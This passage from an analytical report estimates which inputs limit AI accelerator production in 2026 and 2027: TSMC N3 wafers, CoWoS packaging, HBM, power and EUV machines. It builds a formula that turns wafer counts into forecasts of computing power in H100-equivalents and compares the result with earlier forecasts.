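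Still, packaging is easier to expand than logic. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC plans CoWoS around its N3 output, because packaging lines would stand idle without dies to package. Both can then look full at once, although only a lack of wafers is limiting TSMC's output. Customers also have alternatives to TSMC for packaging. The packaging companies ASE and Amkor have taken on CoWoS work, and Google and Amazon use Intel's rival method, EMIB, for some of their chips. TSMC has also signed a packaging agreement with the foundry GlobalFoundries, according to AlphaSense.

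### High-bandwidth memory

HBM has no such alternatives, and making more of it reduces the output of other memory. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a gigabit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabit of ordinary memory (DRAM), and the ratio could approach four with HBM4. Each accelerator also needs more HBM, with Rubin carrying 50 percent more than the first Blackwell. Nvidia wants HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits per second per connection, a speed that memory makers struggle to reach with good yields.

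Memory makers also no longer have a price incentive to convert wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. They used to earn much more on HBM, but by March 2026 the shortage had pushed DRAM margins close to those on HBM contracts, or above them. Chiam and colleagues expect that accelerator makers will have to pay more in the 2027 contracts if they want extra HBM.

Weak sales of phones and PCs would add only modestly to the supply of HBM. A 25 percent fall in consumer shipments would free DRAM equal to nearly 80 percent of 2026 HBM demand, measured in bits. But HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would make only enough to meet 20 to 27 percent of that demand. SemiAnalysis expected a smaller fall, of 10 to 15 percent, and thought memory makers had already allowed for it in their plans.

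The evidence on HBM supply later in the year is only indirect. The memory maker's 86 percent gross margin, mentioned on TSMC's July call, suggests that memory was still very scarce. Yet Nvidia's 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month would need 576,000 stacks of HBM4, so memory makers were supplying at least that many. This evidence doesn't show whether HBM or N3 wafers would have run out first.

### Power and TSMC's account of the shortage

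On TSMC's January 2026 call, quoted in Stratechery, C.C. Wei gave the strongest testimony that power is not the limit. He said he had asked cloud companies whether they would have enough electricity, and they answered that they had started planning for it five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". He said TSMC had also looked into turbines, nuclear plants, server racks and cooling, and had found no problem so far.

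Cloud companies have a reason to play down their power problems, because they want TSMC to build more fabs and allocate more wafers to them. TSMC would bear the cost of idle fabs, so it has an incentive to check their claims. By October it had sent its own team to inspect data-centre construction and power supply in the United States, and Wei said the findings were good, according to 张's transcript. 박 reported that TSMC still estimated that demand exceeded supply after accounting for power, construction and customers' finances.

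This evidence is stronger against power being the limit than against packaging, because "silicon from TSMC" could mean either N3 wafers or CoWoS packaging, both of which TSMC sells. It also does not rule out local power shortages, and Chiam and colleagues still counted data centres and power among the major constraints in March. On the October call, the analyst Laura Chen raised another possible limit, a tight supply of lasers for networks.

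TSMC has consistently said that supply falls short of demand, but it has described the size of the gap differently. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls 'about three times short' of AI demand* (2025) reports that Wei said in November 2025 that advanced capacity was about three times short of what major customers planned to use. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that he called supply "a little bit tight" in June 2026. In July he called the gap "very big". Customers' plans are a poor measure of demand, because buyers who expect rationing ask for more than they need. The 30 to 50 percent gap that analysts assumed in July is more plausible than a factor of three, but it isn't a count of orders either.

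Logic wafers are the most likely limit on accelerator output in late 2026, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the next most likely, by a small margin. Extra N3 wafers would probably increase accelerator output at first, but if many were added, HBM supply would soon become the limit.

### Wafers from phone makers

Reassigning phone makers' N3 wafers is the quickest way to get more logic for AI chips, because the production lines already exist. An accelerator designer with a finished N3 layout could have chips about five months after TSMC started the wafers, allowing three months in the fab and two for packaging.

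Chiam and colleagues expected phones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If phone makers gave up 5 percent of these, the supply available to AI would rise by about 22,000 wafers, or 2 percent. If they gave up 25 percent, it would rise by about 109,000 wafers, or 10 percent. Phone makers could plausibly give up some wafers, because expensive memory is raising the price of phones and reducing sales. TSMC also has reasons to favour accelerators, which have larger dies, use more of its packaging and account for most of its growth.

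TSMC's revenue doesn't show a large shift of capacity from phone chips to AI chips. Phone chips fell from 32 percent of revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to 21 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but because total revenue grew, phone chip sales fell only from about $10.8 billion to $9.8 billion. Meanwhile, sales of chips for high-performance computing, a category that includes AI, rose from $18.5 billion to $31.8 billion. Most of that growth must have come from higher output and prices. However, these figures cover all nodes, and phone makers may have given up N3 wafers as they moved to N2.

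In 2027, AI chips will have less N3 capacity to take from other customers. If AI already uses 86 percent of N3, taking all the rest would increase its supply by only about a sixth.

### Samsung, Intel and Terafab

Samsung and Intel are the only other companies that might make leading AI chips in large numbers outside China. If TSMC has 90 percent of the world's advanced capacity, as Epoch AI assumes, all its rivals together made about 380,000 advanced wafers in 2025. That is about a third as many as the N3 wafers going to AI in 2026, and the rivals already have customers for much of their output.

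Samsung has won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, which TSMC will also make, and has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. These projects could add some chips before the end of the decade. A company that began designing a new accelerator for Samsung or Intel at the end of 2026 would not have large numbers of chips until some time between late 2029 and late 2031, on Wei's timetable for design and volume production. Wei has an interest in making switching from TSMC sound slow, but Stratechery, which favours switching, also says that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years.

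Intel has US government support, which may attract American customers. Its most immediate contribution is in packaging, where EMIB is already easing some of the pressure on CoWoS. That helps if packaging is the limit, but it doesn't add any logic wafers.

Stratechery argues that chip designers should accept the cost and risk of using other foundries, because only the threat of losing business will make TSMC build faster. TSMC's later decisions partly contradict this. It raised its 2026 budget by $8 billion in July without losing a major AI customer, and according to 张, analysts expected it to spend $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027. But Wei said in October that TSMC did not want to leave any business to others, so competition may have influenced the increase.

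Terafab is the least certain of the alternatives. When the project came up in April 2026, TSMC answered that there are no shortcuts in building fabs, according to *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026). By October the two sides were in talks, but Wei gave no size or date for a plant. Even if they agree quickly, Terafab is unlikely to add many wafers before 2029 or 2030 because fabs take so long to build and ramp up.

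## From wafer estimates to forecasts of AI chips and computing power

While logic wafers are the scarcest input, a forecaster can turn an estimate of wafers into an estimate of new computing power by multiplying four numbers:

computing power added = wafers × AI's share × working accelerators per wafer × performance per accelerator

For N3 in 2026, multiplying the first two numbers gives almost 1.1 million wafers for AI. Estimating how many accelerators those wafers would yield takes more guesswork.

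### Accelerators per wafer

A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, which would be enough for 82 dies of 858 square millimetres if no silicon went to waste. But the dies are rectangles and the wafer is round. A common approximation for the number of whole dies is

dies per wafer = πr²/A − 2πr/√(2A)

where r is the wafer's radius and A is the area of one die. The second term removes the incomplete dies along the edge. It comes to about 23 here, so the wafer holds about 60 dies of the largest printable size. Epoch AI also excludes a 3-millimetre ring at the rim, which lowers the count to about 57. Rubin has two such dies, so a wafer has room for about 30 Rubin GPUs before any losses.

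Epoch AI estimates die yields on advanced nodes at 50 to 85 percent, with lower yields for larger dies. Some packages also fail. If 90 percent of packages work, a wafer produces between 14 and 23 Rubin GPUs. The 90 percent is a round assumption, slightly below the 95 to 99 percent that Epoch AI uses for CoWoS-S, a simpler type of packaging.

Chiam and colleagues estimate far fewer chips. In their larger case, a quarter of the 437,000 N3 wafers meant for phones in 2026 would make about 0.7 million Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7s. That is 6.4 Rubins or 13.7 TPUs per wafer. In their smaller case, phone makers give up 5 percent of the wafers, which would make 0.1 million Rubins or 0.3 million TPUs. These figures match the same ratios after rounding.

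The reason for the low Rubin figure has to be inferred. Poor yield alone can't explain it, because that would mean only 21 percent of Rubin's dies work. Production delays alone can't explain it either. If the estimate left out chips that TSMC would finish after December, it would understate Rubins and TPUs by similar proportions. But the TPU figure looks normal, since a wafer would give roughly 14 TPUs if each had two dies near the size limit and about half the dies worked.

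The most likely cause is the other N3 silicon in a Rubin server. Each GPU needs half a Vera CPU and a share of several networking chips. This explanation fits a figure from Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, who said in a March 2026 interview that filling one gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Rubin takes about 55,000 N3 wafers. At 6.4 GPUs per wafer, that is 352,000 GPUs at 2.8 kilowatts each. At 15 per wafer, it would be 825,000 GPUs at only 1.2 kilowatts each, less than the 1.4 kilowatts or so needed for an H100, Nvidia's 2022 accelerator. The H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips.

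The other chips probably don't explain the whole difference. If a wafer yields 14 Rubins, one GPU's own dies use about 7 percent of a wafer, while the SemiAnalysis ratio implies 16 percent. To make up the difference, half a CPU and some networking chips would have to use more N3 silicon than the GPU itself, which seems too much. Low yields in Rubin's first year may account for part of it.

In the formula, 6.4 is still the better number to multiply by AI's 60 percent share, because that share also includes CPUs and networking chips. Using 14 would count the same silicon twice.

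### Performance per accelerator

Forecasters usually express computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, so a TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100e.

How many H100s a Rubin chip equals depends heavily on the number format. AI chips can calculate with 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, and shorter numbers are faster to process but less precise. SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin performs about 3.5 times as many 4-bit and 8-bit operations as Blackwell, but only 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations. If Blackwell equals 2.5 H100s at both 8 and 16 bits, Rubin equals 8.8 H100s at 8 bits and 4 at 16 bits. A wafer used for Rubin then adds 56 H100e at 8 bits and 26 at 16 bits, compared with about 32 for a wafer of TPU v7s. Which chip makes better use of scarce N3 silicon therefore depends on the format its buyers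 need.

These are also theoretical peak speeds. Memory and the links between chips often limit the speed users get. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing capacity.

### Where the growth comes from

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was much faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold. Epoch AI also saw signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant and might only reflect the gap between Blackwell and Rubin.

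Better chips explain a modest part of this 2.5-fold annual growth. Performance for a given chip area has historically risen about 1.35-fold a year, so the amount of silicon in AI chips must have nearly doubled each year (2.5 / 1.35 ≈ 1.85). AI companies could increase their use of silicon that fast because they started with a small share of TSMC's advanced wafers.

The room for AI chips to take a larger share of N3 wafers is running out. If AI's share rises from 60 to 86 percent in 2027, as Chiam and colleagues expect, AI chips will get 1.43 times as many wafers even if N3 output stays the same. After that, taking all the remaining wafers would increase AI's supply by only another 16 percent.

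| Source of growth on N3 | 2026 to 2027 | After 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of wafers | ×1.43 | ×1.16 at most, and only once |
| Total wafer output | About ×1.4 | Depends on new fabs |
| Performance for the same chip area | ×1.35 | ×1.35 a year if the trend continues |

The 2027 factors multiply to 2.7, slightly above the recent growth rate. Growth across all nodes will be lower if TSMC keeps converting N5 lines to N3. If AI's share stays at 86 percent after 2027 and N3 output grows by 25 percent a year (the rate on TSMC's chart for N3 and N5 together), computing power from N3 would grow 1.7-fold a year and double every 16 months.

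A move to N2 could sustain faster growth for a while. AI has only a small share of N2, so accelerator makers could again take wafers from phone makers as well as from new fabs. The small gain in density from N3 to N2 would add little.

### How the AI 2027 forecast treated wafers

The best-known forecast of AI computing power is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published alongside its *AI 2027* scenario. Dean predicted that the world's stock would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He split the annual growth factor of 2.25 into a factor of 1.35 for better chips and 1.65 for more chips.

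Dean based the second number on packaging and HBM. He expected the capacity for each to double every year, then divided by 1.2 because newer packages and memory stacks are harder to make. He thought wafers were "very unlikely" to be the bottleneck before 2028. Accelerators had used at most 3 percent of TSMC's combined N5 and N3 output in 2023, and some of those lines had run at only 70 percent of capacity. He calculated that even if chip production doubled every year, AI would need no more than about 40 percent of that capacity by 2027.

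His forecast of the growth rate has been fairly accurate. He expected annual production to rise from 11 million H100e in 2025 to 25 million in 2026, a factor of 2.3, while Epoch AI measured a factor of 2.5. Google's TPUs from Broadcom alone added about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026.

Dean's conclusion about wafers held up less well because he treated N5 and N3 as one pool, which hid the coming shortage on N3. His estimate of AI's overall share was reasonable, since doubling 3 percent twice gives 12 percent for 2025, close to the 10 percent that Epoch AI later calculated. He expected wafers to become a limit after 2027, cutting annual growth in chip production from a factor of 1.65 to about 1.25. According to Chiam and colleagues, wafers were already a limit by March 2026.

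He also seems to have underestimated how much silicon AI would need. His forecast for 2025 was equivalent to 9 million H100-sized chips. Those chips would take about 230,000 wafers at 60 dies per wafer and a yield of 65 percent, while Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers alone used roughly 400,000.

Some of the error came from the starting figures, because nobody knew exactly how many chips existed. Dean checked his figures for the beginning of 2024 against a 2024 Epoch AI study of whether AI scaling could continue to 2030. That study put Microsoft's and Meta's chip stocks at 150,000 to 600,000 H100e each, a fourfold range. Most of the 90 percent intervals in Epoch AI's newer sales data span a factor of about two.

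### EUV machines as the next limit

In the same March interview, Patel argued that the limit would move again in 2028 or 2029, from fabs to the EUV machines inside them. He began with the wafers needed for a gigawatt of Rubin chips: 55,000 on N3, 6,000 on N5 and 170,000 for memory.

1. An N3 wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so the N3 wafers need 1.1 million passes. With the N5 and memory wafers, the total is about 2 million.
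2. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, which gives 590,000 passes a year. One gigawatt a year therefore occupies about 3.5 machines.
3. The industry has 250 to 300 machines. ASML can make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to slightly over 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700.
4. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives a ceiling of 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year, if every machine worked only for AI.

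The 3.5 machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre they supply costs about $50 billion. Buyers could easily pay ASML more, but Patel doubts that money would speed up production much. Zeiss supplies the optics, and its specialists make about 18 near-perfect mirrors for each machine. ASML's supply chain includes more than ten thousand companies.

An older figure supports Patel's estimate of machine speed. In October 2021, SemiAnalysis said in *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* that ten machines could process about 15,000 wafers a month with 30 to 35 passes per wafer, which works out to 540,000 to 630,000 passes per machine a year. But because that figure dates from 2021, the match also suggests that Patel's ceiling is too low for 2030. He said that throughput had improved rapidly and that he was leaving out further gains for simplicity. If the average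 machine became 50 percent faster, the ceiling would rise to 300 gigawatts.

N3 output is currently limited by a shortage of cleanrooms, not of EUV machines. The 210,000 wafers a month forecast for mid-2027 would require about 85 EUV machines, fewer than a third of the number already installed. Supplying 200 gigawatts a year would take 11 million N3 wafers, or more than 900,000 a month. That is nearly three times the combined N3 and N2 capacity forecast for mid-2027, so fab construction could remain the tighter limit for longer than Patel expects.

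His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested getting round the ceiling by making AI chips on 7-nanometre lines, which can do without EUV. The guest replied that older chips are at a greater disadvantage than their operation counts suggest, because each does less work, so a model has to run on more of them and spends more time moving data between chips. As evidence, he cited a roughly 20-fold difference between Blackwell and its predecessor, Hopper, when running certain models at a fixed speed. But he noted that both use the same process node. The comparison therefore shows how much design and networking matter, and some of those improvements would carry over to a new 7-nanometre chip. He conceded that companies might turn to older fabs if they became desperate enough for computing power.

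Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 scenario about Europe's position in AI, builds on the AI Futures Project's work and the EUV estimate. It gives the project's 2025 forecast as 435 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030 and replaces it with about 370 gigawatts by 2031, mainly because of EUV. Annual growth slows from a factor of 2.2 to 1.25.

Europe 2031 calculates that the world's EUV machines could make 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips between 2026 and 2031, and that half of this would be enough for its forecast. With about 30 gigawatts already in place at the start of 2026, the forecast requires about 340 gigawatts of new chips, which would take 39 to 44 percent of all EUV capacity over the six years. The margin is thin because phones, PCs, ordinary servers and their memory would have to share the rest.

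### How errors multiply

Errors in the formula's factors multiply, so the result can be quite uncertain even if each factor seems fairly well known. The table applies the formula to N3 wafers made in 2027, assuming for simplicity that Nvidia uses all of AI's share for Rubin servers. The low and high values are illustrative.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers | 2.2 million | 2.5 million | 2.8 million |
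| AI's share | 70% | 86% | 90% |
| Rubin GPUs per wafer, allowing for other server chips | 5 | 6.4 | 10 |
| H100e per GPU, at 8 bits | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Computing power added | 68 million H100e | 121 million H100e | 222 million H100e |

The high result is more than three times the low one, even though the wafer counts differ by only 27 percent. The three errors are unlikely to all fall in the same direction. If they are independent, the likely range narrows to roughly 85 million to 190 million H100e, with the high end still more than twice the low end.

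The choice of chip affects the result as much as these errors do. If Google used all the wafers for TPU v7s instead, the central result would fall to 68 million H100e. Counting Rubin's 16-bit operations would lower it to 55 million. Some chips sold in 2027 will come from wafers that TSMC started in 2026, when output was lower, so sales that year should fall short of the central result.

The wafer counts are probably the most reliable input. For 2025, Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of N3 wafers were only 4 to 13 percent above those of SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price of $20,000 a wafer may have been too low for some quarters. Using that price for late 2026 would probably overestimate the number of wafers by 25 to 40 percent.

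AI's share and the number of GPUs per wafer both come from SemiAnalysis, and their errors may partly cancel. The firm presumably estimates AI's wafer demand by dividing its chip forecast by the number of chips per wafer. If it assumes too few chips per wafer, its figure for AI's share will be too high, but multiplying the two will still give the original chip forecast. The errors would not cancel in this way if a forecaster combined the firm's 86 percent figure for AI's share with someone else's yield estimate.

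A harder problem is that actual shipments account for far fewer wafers than 60 percent of N3 output. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and by December Nvidia was shipping at least 216,000 Rubin GPUs a quarter. At the ratios implied by Chiam and colleagues, those chips would use about 92,000 N3 wafers a quarter, even if all the TPUs were on N3. Sixty percent of N3 output in the third quarter is about 300,000 wafers.

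Some of the remainder is chips from Amazon, AMD and other companies, and some is wafers not yet made into finished accelerators. There could be many such wafers while Rubin production is rising fast. If they are the main explanation, Rubin shipments should climb steeply in the first half of 2027. If they don't, AI's share of N3 in 2026 was probably well below 60 percent.
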